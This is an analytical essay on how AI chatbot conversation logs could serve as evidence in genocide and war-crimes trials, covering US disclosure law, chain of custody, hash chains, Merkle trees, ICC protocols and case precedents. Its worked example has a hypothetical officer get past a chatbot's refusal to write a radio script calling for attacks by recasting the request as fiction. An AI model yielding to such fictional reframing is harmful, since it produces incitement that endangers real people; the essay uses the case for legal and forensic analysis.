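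Most of the International Court of Justice's reasoning on intent concerned what soldiers did. Its judgment has 48 paragraphs on the factors that pointed to intent, and three of them deal with hate speech. The others cover matters such as the selection of Rohingya villages for attack, sexual violence, the targeting of children, and the scale of the operations. Paragraph counts are a crude measure of how much weight the court gave each factor, but the Facebook posts would have proved little about intent without the evidence from the villages.

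The Gambia claimed that the posts were a separate violation, direct and public incitement to commit genocide, but the Court rejected this by 14 votes to one. It agreed that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but was not satisfied that the people who wrote them had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya, or that the posts directly called for genocide. The posts could therefore help to show the state's intent when the judges combined them with evidence of killings, even though they did not establish incitement.

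According to the IIMM, the judges gave considerable weight to its witness statements and six of its analytical reports because its methods were rigorous. The IIMM had shared nine reports and does not name the six. The Court gives the same figure of 43 pages as the Facebook report, so the judges probably used that report, but it is less certain that it was one of the six.

The majority found genocidal intent without the private messages. The six dissenters accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain what the army did. A message in which a commander stated the purpose of the operations might have settled that disagreement either way. On incitement, messages about what the posts were meant to achieve could have been evidence of intent, but they could not have made a vague post into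 a direct call for genocide. Nobody outside Facebook knows whether either kind of message exists.

### From Facebook pages to chatbot prompts

Facebook had unusual reasons to preserve this material. By August 2018, UN investigators had publicly criticized Facebook's role in Myanmar, and the company was removing the accounts of one of the most powerful people in the country. An AI provider that bans the media officer in the hypothetical case sees a single abusive account, perhaps one of thousands that week. It may keep the data for a while in case the officer appeals, as Facebook does, but it would have no warning that a court might want the data years later.

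The Gambia also knew what to ask for, because Facebook had announced the removals. Some of the pages carried the names of the army and its commander, and millions of people had followed the pages. AI companies occasionally report misuse they have stopped, but they seldom identify the accounts. A litigant who suspected that an armed group had used a chatbot, but didn't know which account it had used, would have to ask the provider to search other people's conversations. A judge applying Section 1782 could easily find that too intrusive.

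The biggest difference is that chatbot conversations have no public part. The Gambia could not get the private messages but could still use thousands of public posts. If the Stored Communications Act protects chatbot conversations, which courts have not settled, a litigant in The Gambia's position would get the media officer's name, payment details and login history, but none of the prompts.

Consent is also harder to obtain for chatbot records. The Act lets a provider release a message if either the sender or the recipient agrees, so a defector who had received orders through Facebook could have authorized the company to disclose them. A chatbot prompt has no human recipient, so only the officer who wrote it could consent, unless a court decided that the AI company was itself the recipient.

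The part of Faruqui's order about Facebook's internal investigation applies best to AI providers. Even if the Act protected the chats, a court could order a provider to produce its reviewer notes, classifier scores and ban decision, with any quotations from the chats removed. The notes might then be the only description of the prompts that a foreign litigant could get. A prosecutor who can get a warrant could also learn from them that the chats were worth obtaining.

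If courts decide instead that the Act does not cover chatbots, either side in a case could use Section 1782 to obtain the prompts as well. Myanmar, like The Gambia, was an "interested person" in the ICJ proceedings, and a government in its position could ask an American court for the chats of activists who had helped document its crimes. The activists' main protection would be the judge's discretion to refuse.

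## Keeping a record provably unaltered

Whoever obtains the media officer's chats, whether by warrant, European order or Section 1782, will receive a file that someone at the provider exported from a database. In court, the prosecutor will need evidence beyond the company's word that nobody changed the chats before or during the export.

Prosecutors usually rely on the chain of custody to show that a record hasn't been altered. A gap in the chain doesn't necessarily keep an item out of court, but judges give more weight to evidence with a well-documented history, according to PILPG's *Chain of Custody*, a guide for people who document human rights abuses.

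### A log has no physical original

When police seize a phone, they can lock it away, make an exact copy of its memory and examine only the copy. *The Correlations between Human Rights and International Criminal Investigations* (International Nuremberg Principles Academy, 2025) calls these stages seizing, imaging and analyzing. Investigators can hardly seize an AI provider's servers, because those also hold the conversations of millions of other people. The officer's chats may be stored in several databases and backups, and a program assembles them on request. The exported file is the closest thing to an original, and a company employee makes it, probably with no investigator watching.

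Whoever controls the record at each step has to document what happened to it.

| Step | What to document | Who documents it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Times, account, text, model version, any failures in logging | The provider's logging system, plus an engineer who can explain it |
| Export | Reason for the export, exact search, date range, software, anything left out | The employee who ran the search |
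| Sealing | Hash and method used, signature, outside timestamp | The provider and the timestamping service |
| Transfer | Sender, recipient, date, method, hash on arrival | Both sides |
| Storage | Location, everyone who opened the file, moves to new equipment, repeated hash checks | Whoever holds the file |
| Production | Which copy went to court, conversions, redactions | The party that submits it |

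Export is the easiest step to get wrong without anyone noticing. A search in the wrong time zone could miss the first hours of a conversation, and a filter could drop messages that the officer had deleted. If the employee who runs the export keeps the exact search, another expert can check it. In *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, Quick (2026) argues that the court should expect a log of the source device, time, tools, investigator and hash whenever someone acquires digital evidence. For a provider's records, the log would name the employee as the investigator. That employee may have left the company long before a trial, so a statement signed at the time of the export is much better evidence than one written later from memory.

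Both the sender and the recipient should record each transfer. BSI's *Digital chain of custody for CBRNE evidence*, a specification for evidence from chemical, biological, nuclear and similar incidents, requires the log to identify who has custody at each transfer point. The provider should also send the hash separately from the file, since someone who intercepted both could replace both. In storage, the holder can follow the Berkeley Protocol by leaving the originals untouched and working from copies.

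### Hashes, timestamps and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the officer's chats would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not who made them or when.

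To get a trusted timestamp, the provider sends the hash, but not the chats, to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. This proves that the file existed by then. If the provider exports the chats in 2031 and gets a timestamp that day, the timestamp is no evidence that the chats were unchanged between 2027 and 2031.

A digital signature shows that someone with access to a secret key vouched for the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because it doesn't prove which person signed, the company also has to document who had access to the secret key. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, seals a whole session by combining three techniques that are older than chatbots: a signature, a trusted timestamp and a log of the kind described below.

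### Three entries and one alteration

A hash chain protects a sequence of entries by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, calculates each hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and its content:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, i is the entry's number, mᵢ is its content, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the calculation starts from an agreed value, h₀.

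Suppose the officer's log has three entries:

1. At 09:14 the officer uploads the list of names and asks the chatbot to sort it by home village.
2. At 09:31 the officer asks for a radio script that calls for attacks on one village, and the chatbot refuses.
3. At 09:33 the officer asks for the same script as fiction, and the chatbot writes it.

Years later, someone with access to the database deletes the refusal from entry 2, which makes the third request look more innocent. A verifier recalculates the chain from the start. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

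| Entry | Hash when written | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | c07e | 5b26 |
| 3 | 81d4 | e913 |

Entry 1 still matches its stored hash, but entry 2 does not, so the verifier can tell that someone changed it. If the forger also replaces the stored hash of entry 2 with 5b26, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because entry 3's hash depended on the original value, c07e.

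A forger who controls the whole database can also replace the last hash, 81d4, to make the false chain consistent. The verifier can detect this only with a copy of 81d4 kept where the forger couldn't reach it, such as at a timestamping service or a court. *aiAuthZ* makes the same point about its own design. With only that copy, the verifier would know that the log had changed but not which entry.

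### Merkle trees

A large provider can't practically give a court its whole log to prove that three entries are genuine. A Merkle tree solves this. The provider hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the first entry belongs to the tree, the provider reveals the entry along with b and the combined hash of c and d. The verifier calculates the root from these and compares it with a copy stored elsewhere. For a log of a million entries, each proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 kilobytes. The same method already protects billions of the certificates that browsers use to check websites' identities.

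The provider could deposit one root a day with an outside institution and later prove that the officer's prompt was in that day's log, without revealing anyone else's prompts.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested three layers of protection by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten different points. A simple hash chain detected nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last event because no later event could expose the change. Adding Merkle trees detected all ten. Neither method detected a fork, in which a provider keeps two complete histories and could show one to a prosecutor and the other to a defense lawyer. Publishing the Merkle roots on a public blockchain exposed every fork in the test.

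Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between parties who have not agreed on a neutral institution beforehand. Atrocity cases fit that description, since nobody knows in 2027 which court will want the chats in 2035. But a judge can hear evidence about whether a timestamping service was reliable, so it would probably be enough for a provider to deposit its roots with two or three independent services.

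### False and missing entries

None of this shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a faulty clock recorded 09:31 as 19:31, the chain will preserve the wrong time. If someone stole the officer's password, the log will preserve the thief's prompts under the officer's name. An intruder who controls the server can also write false entries, and the system will seal them like any others.

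Omissions are harder to detect. If the provider never logs a prompt, every hash will still match. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI agent's own software kept. The hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a second log outside the software flagged all 28. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that people still have to trust the operator if it also runs the tamper-evident log.

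A hash cannot prove that a log is complete, and this affects the two sides in a trial differently. A prosecutor needs only one authentic entry to show that an officer asked a chatbot for a call to violence, but an officer who claims to have asked it to tone down an earlier draft needs the log to be complete. The provider may want to leave out some entries, such as an answer that makes its safety systems look bad. Independent records help because an internet company's connection data might show a session missing from the provider's log, and the officer's phone might contain the missing messages.

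A seal protects a record only from the time it is applied. A chain that begins when a message arrives covers the whole time the message is on the server, but one that begins when a reviewer bans the account leaves the days before the ban unprotected. If the provider seals nothing until a court asks, perhaps six years later, the technical evidence covers only the last few weeks, and everything earlier depends on testimony about the company's ordinary security. A law that requires preservation but doesn't mention sealing could therefore produce a large archive of records that are easy to dispute.

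### Why nobody can rerun the conversation

An expert can check some computer records by repeating the calculation and seeing whether the result matches. This rarely works with a chatbot. The model generates text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one of the likelier ones at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Even with the randomness turned off, a hosted system may give different answers to the same prompt, because it processes many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which piece is ranked most likely.

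If a defense expert enters the officer's prompt and gets a refusal, this doesn't show that the logged answer is false. A hundred refusals in a hundred attempts would be more troubling, but only if the expert had recreated the original conditions. For that, the record needs:

- the exact model version and settings, including temperature
- the system instructions, and the version of any safety filter
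- the earlier messages in the conversation, and anything the system remembered about the user
- the files, web pages and search results that the system retrieved

Web pages change, so recording a link is not enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues record a hash of each retrieved source, along with the versions of the software and safety rules. A hash can confirm that a copy of a page matches the one retrieved, but only if someone kept a copy. The record leaves out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. This omission matters little in a case against the officer, since the reasoning isn't the officer's words.

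Providers retire old models, often long before a war crimes case would reach trial. After that, outsiders usually can't run a closed model, and the provider can do so only if it has kept the weights and working software. With both, an expert could calculate, piece by piece, how likely the model was to produce the logged answer. An extremely improbable answer would suggest that someone had altered the log or recorded the wrong settings. This is technically possible but not an established forensic method, and keeping the software running for decades would be a considerable burden.

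The officer's prompts are still just as useful. A prompt is what the user entered, so an expert has nothing to regenerate, and prosecutors can rely on the seal and the custody record.

### What sealing costs

Protecting records against undetected changes takes little computing time. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event with every layer of protection took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, partly because the protected entries also contained more structured information. Putting the roots of 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 at the prices they assumed. Most of their data was synthetic, but a check on 38 real agent events showed a similar pattern.

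*AuditWeave* (2026) measured a rate of about 44,600 protected events per second on a single processor core. This was 93 times slower than adding items to an ordinary list in memory, but users would not notice the delay because generating a chatbot's answer takes much longer.

At 240 extra bytes per event, a service with a billion messages a day would need about 240 gigabytes more storage a day, which is trivial for a large AI company. These are research systems for AI agents, so applying their figures to consumer chats is an inference. Even if sealing the logs took ten times as much storage, that would be a weak reason not to do it. The main expenses are more likely to be staff, key management and safe storage over many years.

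Structured logs can also make searches more precise. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for one safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured log returned only the right entry. More precise searches of misuse records would mean investigators read fewer irrelevant conversations.

### From the company to The Hague

Suppose the ICC's prosecutor obtains the officer's chats through Ireland. Staff in California export the file and send it to the company's Irish subsidiary, which gives it to the Irish authorities under a court order. They pass it to the prosecutor, who submits it to the Registry, the court's administrative office. At each of these four handovers, the recipient should recalculate the hash before doing anything else.

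The court has a standard form for such material. The ICC's *Unified Technical protocol (“E-court Protocol”)* (2020) lists the information that should accompany each item of evidence, including a document number, date, author, recipient, source and level of confidentiality. One field lists everyone who had custody, in order and with dates. For the officer's file, part of it might read:

2031-03-04 from provider's Irish subsidiary to Irish police; 2031-04-18 from Irish police to ICC prosecutor

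The party that collected an electronic item must preserve the original. Parties have to convert material into a standard format before using it in the courtroom, and a converted copy has a different hash, so an expert who wants to check the provider's hash needs the file as the provider supplied it. A redacted version gets its own number and a reference to the unredacted document. The ICC's updated *Unified Technical protocol* of May 2023 accepts newer formats such as PDF and keeps the duty to preserve originals.

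The "Digital Signature" field in the 2020 version actually holds a hash made with MD5, an old method. Researchers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash, and Quick notes that the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, exploited this weakness to forge signatures. It is still very hard to create a file that matches the MD5 hash of somebody else's existing file, so the field gives some protection against later tampering, but much less against tampering by whoever created the file. A provider should also supply a SHA-256 hash.

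The form also fits chatbot records badly. For most electronic files, the main date is the date of the last modification, which for an export could be years after the conversation. The author field expects a person, but a chatbot wrote half of the text. The suggested document types include emails, notebooks and receipts but not AI conversations, although the list is open to additions. The text fields accept only Western European characters, so names in Burmese or Arabic script have to be transliterated and may be spelled inconsistently. The prosecutor could deal with most of this in a covering statement, as long as the export contains the right times and labels every message as a prompt or an output.

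The 2020 version of the protocol has a field for hashes and another for the custody chain, so Quick overstates the problem in writing that its fields do not address them. But the custody field only names the holders, and Quick is right that a list of holders doesn't show what each of them did to the file. The list might also leave out the years the chats spent on the provider's servers, when an employee could have edited them.

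In September 2026, the ICC considered a request from lawyers for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president charged with crimes against humanity, to add a field to its E-Court Protocol for expert verification of online and user-generated evidence. The lawyers argued that a web address doesn't show how investigators found an item or whether anyone edited it, according to Millenas' *Duterte camp asks ICC to tighten verification of digital evidence* (2026). They wanted each expert report to include the hash from the time of capture, as DZRH's *FPRRD camp asks ICC to amend E-Court Protocol, add expert verification* reports.

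The prosecution replied that an anonymous social media post might need an expert, but that material from an official government website would not (Millenas, *ICC prosecution opposes Duterte defense bid to require expert reports*, 2026). On September 28 the judges rejected the defense's request, which they thought would in effect require an expert report for all digital evidence and could needlessly delay the trial (Millenas, *ICC rejects Duterte bid on digital evidence*, 2026). They did add a field for the web address where investigators found an item, but this does not help with a private chat.

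In that case, the judges directed that the defense first identify a problem with a particular item and that the prosecution then decide whether it needs supporting material. If other judges handled provider records the same way, the prosecutor might not be asked how the company exported them until shortly before trial. The prosecutor could answer properly only if the company had documented the export when it happened.

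### Deleting an entry without breaking the chain

Privacy law often requires companies to delete personal data, while a hash chain is designed to reveal deletions. If the provider simply erases entry 2 from the officer's log, a verifier can't tell whether the provider was following the law or hiding something.

One solution is to encrypt each entry with its own key and build the chain from hashes of the entries rather than from their text. When the retention period ends, the provider destroys the key. Nobody can then read the entry, but its hash remains and the chain can still be verified. *aiAuthZ* also erases the encrypted text, but keeps the row, marks it as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain as a new event.

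Destroying an entry's key makes the entry unreadable only if the key can't be recovered. If a backup contains another copy, the provider can still read the entry. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, software calculates each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so it can recalculate a destroyed key as long as the batch key exists. A separate random key for each conversation would avoid that problem. The remaining hash can also reveal a short message. If the hash comes from the readable text, an outsider could guess a message such as "yes," hash the guess and compare the two. Hashing the encrypted version instead prevents this.

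It is uncertain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under EU data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues think the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether the leftover metadata can still be linked to a person. They present key destruction as a practical method and do not claim that it satisfies the law.

Separate keys also allow limited disclosure. A provider can give a court the keys to the officer's three entries and keep the rest of the log closed. But anyone who obtains a master key can open every entry under it, which is one reason some proposals split keys between institutions.

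With this design, the provider preserves the officer's record by exempting its keys from scheduled destruction when the reviewer bans the account. If the provider destroys the keys anyway, the words are lost, but the chain still shows that the entries existed and when they became unreadable. A court could then compare that date with the date of the first request for the chats.

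## How courts weigh provider records and what a chat log can prove

Even an unaltered log of the media officer's chats can prove little, because judges still have to decide whether the officer wrote the prompts, what they meant and whether they led to anything. No international court appears to have ruled on a chatbot log. The closest precedents are cases involving videos, money transfers and telephone records, and a few domestic trials in which prosecutors showed juries what a defendant had typed.

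### What the ICC lets in

ICC judges decide cases without a jury, and the Rome Statute gives them few reasons to exclude evidence. They consider whether an item is relevant, how much it helps to prove (its probative value) and whether using it would prejudice a fair trial. The officer's request for a radio script is plainly relevant if killings followed the broadcast. Its probative value depends on who typed it. The prosecutor could prejudice the trial by also submitting hundreds of chats about the officer's private life, or by giving the defense the log the night before a hearing.

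The judges can put off most of these decisions. In many trials they have accepted items as "submitted" and weighed them only in the final judgment, alongside the other evidence. The ICC's appeals judges approved this practice in 2018 in *Bemba et al.*, a case about bribing witnesses. The practice helps a prosecutor whose log has a weak custody history, because a phone found later may contain the same messages. But the defense may have to contest every item without knowing which ones the judges take seriously.

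The ICC has no general ban on hearsay, and its rules do not require corroboration, though Wilmshurst and colleagues point out that prosecutors often look for it. In *Bemba et al.*, the defense objected that nobody had properly verified some photos from Facebook, and the judges found that other evidence had established the same facts. Similarly, if a witness saw the officer write the script and the recording is clear, the judges might never need to decide whether the log of the officer's chats is reliable.

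The ICC can also admit illegally obtained evidence. The judges must exclude it only if someone violated the Rome Statute or internationally recognized human rights to get it, and the violation either casts substantial doubt on its reliability or means that using it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. The court applied this rule to company records in *Bemba et al.* Austrian authorities had given the prosecutor Western Union records of payments linked to witnesses, and an Austrian court later found fault with the orders behind the disclosure. The trial judges accepted that the right to privacy had been violated but kept the records in evidence. If an AI provider released the officer's chats in breach of the Stored Communications Act, the ICC would probably not exclude them for that reason alone, though this is an inference from a case about money transfers.

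National courts treat digital evidence differently. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that the European prosecutions of fighters who posed with bodies all took place in civil law countries, where judges take an active part in gathering evidence. In common law countries such as Britain and Australia, digital evidence typically needs more support from witnesses or further inquiries, so the same chat log might be harder to rely on in Britain than in Germany.

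### Videos and Facebook material at the ICC

Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi helped direct the destruction of mausoleums in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012, while armed Islamist groups occupied the city. Videos showed him at the sites and recorded him explaining the attacks. The prosecutor matched the footage with satellite images to establish where and when each attack took place. Al-Mahdi pleaded guilty, and in 2016 the ICC sentenced him to nine years in prison. The judges still had to check that the facts supported the plea, but nobody disputed that the videos were genuine or that he was the man in them. The case is therefore a poor guide to how the court would handle a log that the defense calls a forgery.

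In August 2017 ICC judges issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over the murder of 33 people. They relied heavily on videos that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot them. A second warrant in 2018 added ten more killings, also filmed. Judges can issue a warrant on reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Al-Werfalli was reportedly shot dead in 2021, and the court closed the case the following year, so the videos never reached a trial.

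Facebook material has been less important in completed ICC trials. In July 2025 the court convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, leaders of the anti-balaka militias in the Central African Republic. In October it convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Janjaweed militia leader in Darfur. Facebook material came up in both cases, but neither conviction seems to have depended on it, and witnesses mattered far more. This isn't surprising for Abd-Al-Rahman, whose crimes took place in 2003 and 2004, when Facebook barely existed. A prosecutor with a chat log can't yet point to an ICC conviction built on private messages from a technology company, though neither outcome means that the court considers platform records unreliable.

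### Telephone records in the Hariri case

The closest precedent for using a company's bulk records as proof is *Ayyash et al.*, a case at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon. The tribunal tried four men in their absence over a bombing in Beirut on February 14, 2005, that killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister, and 21 other people. There was little direct evidence of who had taken part, so the prosecution relied on records that Lebanese telephone companies had created in the ordinary course of business. The records listed the numbers, times and durations of calls and the cell towers that handled them, but not what the callers said.

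Investigators worked from anonymous phones to named people roughly as follows.

1. They looked for phones that behaved strangely. One group of phones, which the prosecution named the red network, called only one another and went silent for good minutes before the explosion.
2. They compared the towers these phones had used with Hariri's movements. In the preceding weeks the phones had often been close to places he visited.
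3. They looked for an ordinary mobile that traveled with each anonymous one. If two phones kept using neighboring towers for weeks and were never far apart at the same time, the same person had probably carried both.
4. They identified the owner of the ordinary mobile from calls to relatives, documents and witnesses.

In August 2020 the trial judges convicted Salim Ayyash and acquitted the other three men for lack of evidence. They found no evidence that Hezbollah's leaders were involved. In March 2022 the appeals judges reversed two of the acquittals, drawing stronger inferences from the circumstantial evidence than the trial judges had. The records could show in detail how a team had coordinated, but judges disagreed about who belonged to it.

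The defense also argued that the prosecution had obtained the records in violation of the right to privacy. UN investigators and later the tribunal's prosecutor had received data on mobile phone traffic across the whole country without a court order. The trial judges disagreed with the defense in 2015, and the appeals judges upheld their decision that year. The judges held that Security Council resolutions and the tribunal's own legal framework gave the investigators enough authority to obtain the data without a judge's approval.

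This ruling would help someone seeking the officer's login history more than someone seeking the prompts, because login history is like call records, which contain no conversation. Prompts are content, and often reveal more than a phone call does. Lebanon also had a duty to cooperate that the United States does not owe to the ICC. The method of attribution is much easier to apply to AI providers' records than the ruling is.

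### Who typed the prompt

A provider's records identify an account. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors had obtained chats from Facebook with a certificate from the company. A federal appeals court held that the certificate could not by itself show who had written the messages. Prosecutors needed other evidence to link Browne to them, and they had it, including personal details in the chats that matched his life. A certificate from an AI company would probably have the same limit.

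The media officer could say that six people in the press office shared the account, or that someone had stolen the password. Investigators could respond by adapting the method from the Hariri case and comparing the account's logins with the movements of the officer's mobile phone. If the logins followed the phone from headquarters to a relative's house and back, a shared office computer would be a poor explanation. Chats from the same session might also mention the officer's medical appointment or a child's name. Wilmshurst and colleagues list upload times, usernames and login history among the evidence that can help identify a perpetrator on social media.

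Evidence must link the accused to the particular prompt. Suppose the officer used the account every morning, but someone logged in from another city on the night of the request for the script. Evidence of the officer's normal use would then help the defense, because it would make the unusual login stand out. A newer problem is that some AI agents send prompts to other models on their own, so a request in an API log may contain words that no person typed. Providers should record which text the user entered and which text software generated, and preserve the user's original instruction to the agent.

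### What the words meant

The trials over the Palisades Fire show how differently people can read the same chat history. Federal prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of starting a brush fire in Los Angeles on January 1, 2025. They said it smoldered underground for six days and then flared into a wildfire that killed 12 people. According to the Associated Press report *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial over deadly 2025 Palisades* (Ding and Weber, 2026), investigators reviewed thousands of conversations in which he had used ChatGPT as a kind of diary. In one, he asked why he was angry all the time.

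Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that months before the fire, Rinderknecht repeatedly asked for images of a city in flames and floods, and cursed at the chatbot when it objected that the scenes were too violent. The images were about wealth inequality. A prosecutor could present them as a fantasy of destruction, and a defense lawyer could call them political art. His anger at the refusals doesn't show which reading is right, since an artist might have been just as annoyed.

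The most important prompt came while the first fire was burning, when Rinderknecht asked whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. He screen-recorded the question and his emergency calls, and prosecutors argued that he was trying to mislead investigators. But someone who had carelessly dropped a cigarette might ask the same question in a panic. His lawyer, Steven Haney, later complained that prosecutors introduced a cigarette theory at the retrial after maintaining that Rinderknecht had used a lighter (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). If Haney is right, the question that prosecutors first used as evidence of a cover story also fit one of their own explanations of the fire.

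The first trial ended in a mistrial on June 26, 2026, with jurors split ten to two for acquittal. One of the ten told reporters that Rinderknecht was "just being human" in his chats and that she often talked to ChatGPT too. She was also unconvinced that he had been alone at the scene, partly because phone company data was missing. In Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026), the law professor Laurie Levenson said that prosecutors had assumed the ChatGPT evidence would be very persuasive, but that it had failed to persuade at least some jurors. Other lawyers thought the main difficulty was connecting the first fire to the second.

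On November 20 a second jury convicted him on two counts. Eastman (2026), writing for a conservative blog in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, reports that jurors cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence, so the change in outcome should not be credited to the chat logs. Together, the two trials suggest that a large collection of angry chats can help portray a defendant without settling what the defendant did.

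The officer's log would raise similar questions. Historians, novelists and researchers ask chatbots for violent propaganda, and some people do it only to see whether the system will refuse. The officer may have presented a refused request as fiction to trick the chatbot, or may have been writing a play and clumsily correcting the request. Earlier drafts of the play would support the innocent explanation, but the name of a real village and a broadcast date would make it very hard to believe.

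The chatbot's replies matter too. If the officer asked for a "stronger" script and the chatbot suggested naming a village, a prosecutor who quoted only the final text would mislead the judges about where the threat came from. The officer might still be guilty, having read the suggestion, kept it and broadcast it.

### From asking to acting

Haney also pointed out that investigators had found no evidence that Rinderknecht searched for how to commit arson or bought fire-starting materials. Chats about anger or guilt are at most circumstantial evidence. A request for practical help would be stronger evidence, though people ask about many things they never do.

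Other domestic cases suggest that what a chat log can prove depends heavily on its timing and whether it matches the conduct. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin 2026) describes Ja-Zion Robertson, who asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who came onto his property with hostile intent and later received 25 years for first-degree murder. On its own, his question could have been about self-defense law. Ryan Schaefer, whom investigators linked to a vandalism spree, told ChatGPT that he had been smashing car windshields and asked whether he would go to jail. Because his messages described something he had already done, investigators could compare them with the damage.

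In a Florida case, OpenAI alerted the FBI to a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Local police identified her and learned that the user, Darren Zhou, had been writing to her anonymously, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The police said the chats made the threats more credible. Zhou pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years of probation. The log helped to explain messages he had sent outside the chatbot.

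TechSpot cites a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot conversations in only 12 public court cases over two years. That is too few to tell how persuasive such evidence usually is, and many investigations never become public. Police often find the chats on a suspect's phone and do not need the provider's copy. Atrocity investigators are less likely to have the phone, at least before an arrest.

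### Three possible charges against the officer

A charge of direct and public incitement to genocide would rest on the broadcast. The log could help to show intent, for instance if the officer asked for words that would persuade listeners to "finish" the minority, but it could not make a vague broadcast direct. In the appeal over Rwanda's RTLM radio, the judges considered how listeners would have understood coded language in its context. A private prompt can't establish that, though it could show that the officer chose a code word because the audience knew it.

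To convict the officer of ordering a crime, the prosecutor would have to prove that the officer had authority over the people who carried it out and instructed them to commit it. A media officer may have had no such authority. A chat in which the officer drafts an order does not prove that the order was given, so the prosecutor would also need the sent message, a radio intercept or testimony from a fighter who received the order. Under the Rome Statute, the crime must at least have been attempted.

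The log might be more useful against the officer's superior. Suppose one prompt reads, "The commander wants the village named before Friday." The ICC could consider the prompt even though it is hearsay, but the officer might have invented the instruction to sound important. The prompt would be much stronger evidence if phone records showed a call from the commander ten minutes earlier and fighters attacked the village that Friday.

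Aiding a crime may be the charge that best fits the list of names. The Rome Statute covers someone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The uploaded list and the instruction to sort it by home village would show what help the officer prepared. The prosecutor would still need evidence that the attackers received the list and that it helped them. A copy found in a fighter's pocket, with the same unusual spelling mistakes, would be strong evidence that they received it. If the officer said the list was for distributing food, the surrounding chats could decide the issue. The tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia held that knowing assistance was enough, so a national court that follows their case law might convict on a log that showed knowledge but no clear purpose.

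*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026), which discusses military systems that recommend targets, proposes extending accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. If courts accepted this proposal, a record of the warnings a system displayed, and of who dismissed them, could become central evidence.

### Evidence that helps the accused

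The officer may need the log as much as the prosecutor does. Other chats could show that a colleague used the account, that the officer tried to soften a commander's draft, or that the officer asked how to warn the village. The ICC's prosecutor must investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally, and must give the defense any evidence the prosecution has that may help the accused. But these duties don't help the officer if the provider has already deleted the chats.

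Selective preservation could therefore skew a trial without anyone intending it. If a safety classifier flags violent requests and the company saves only flagged exchanges, it would keep the call for an attack and delete the harmless-looking conversation that explained it. The surviving record would usually look worse for the officer than the full one, though it would occasionally look better, such as when the classifier missed a coded instruction. Preserving the whole account for a period before and after the flagged exchange would be fairer to the accused, but it would expose more private material, including information about people unconnected to the case.

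If part of the log is missing, judges can give the rest less weight instead of throwing it out, and any reasonable doubt should benefit the accused. That protection is limited, because the defense may struggle to explain what the missing chats would have shown.

Confidentiality can cause similar unfairness even when the evidence still exists. In 2008 ICC judges halted the trial of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, because the prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents, many from the UN, on condition of confidentiality and could not show them to the defense. Some might have helped Lubanga. The trial went ahead only after the UN and other sources agreed to disclosure. An AI company that gave the prosecutor chats on condition that its safety methods stay secret could create the same problem.

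Military secrecy makes this worse. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) examines material that armed forces collect and courts later use. Soldiers may have only minutes at a site, and they often fail to record where they found an item or who handled it, which makes judges more likely to exclude it or refuse to rely on it. Security agencies may also insist on restrictions that conflict with the accused's right to see exonerating evidence. If government troops captured the officer's laptop, the chats stored on it would have both problems. Either side could then use the provider's copy to check what the troops handed over.

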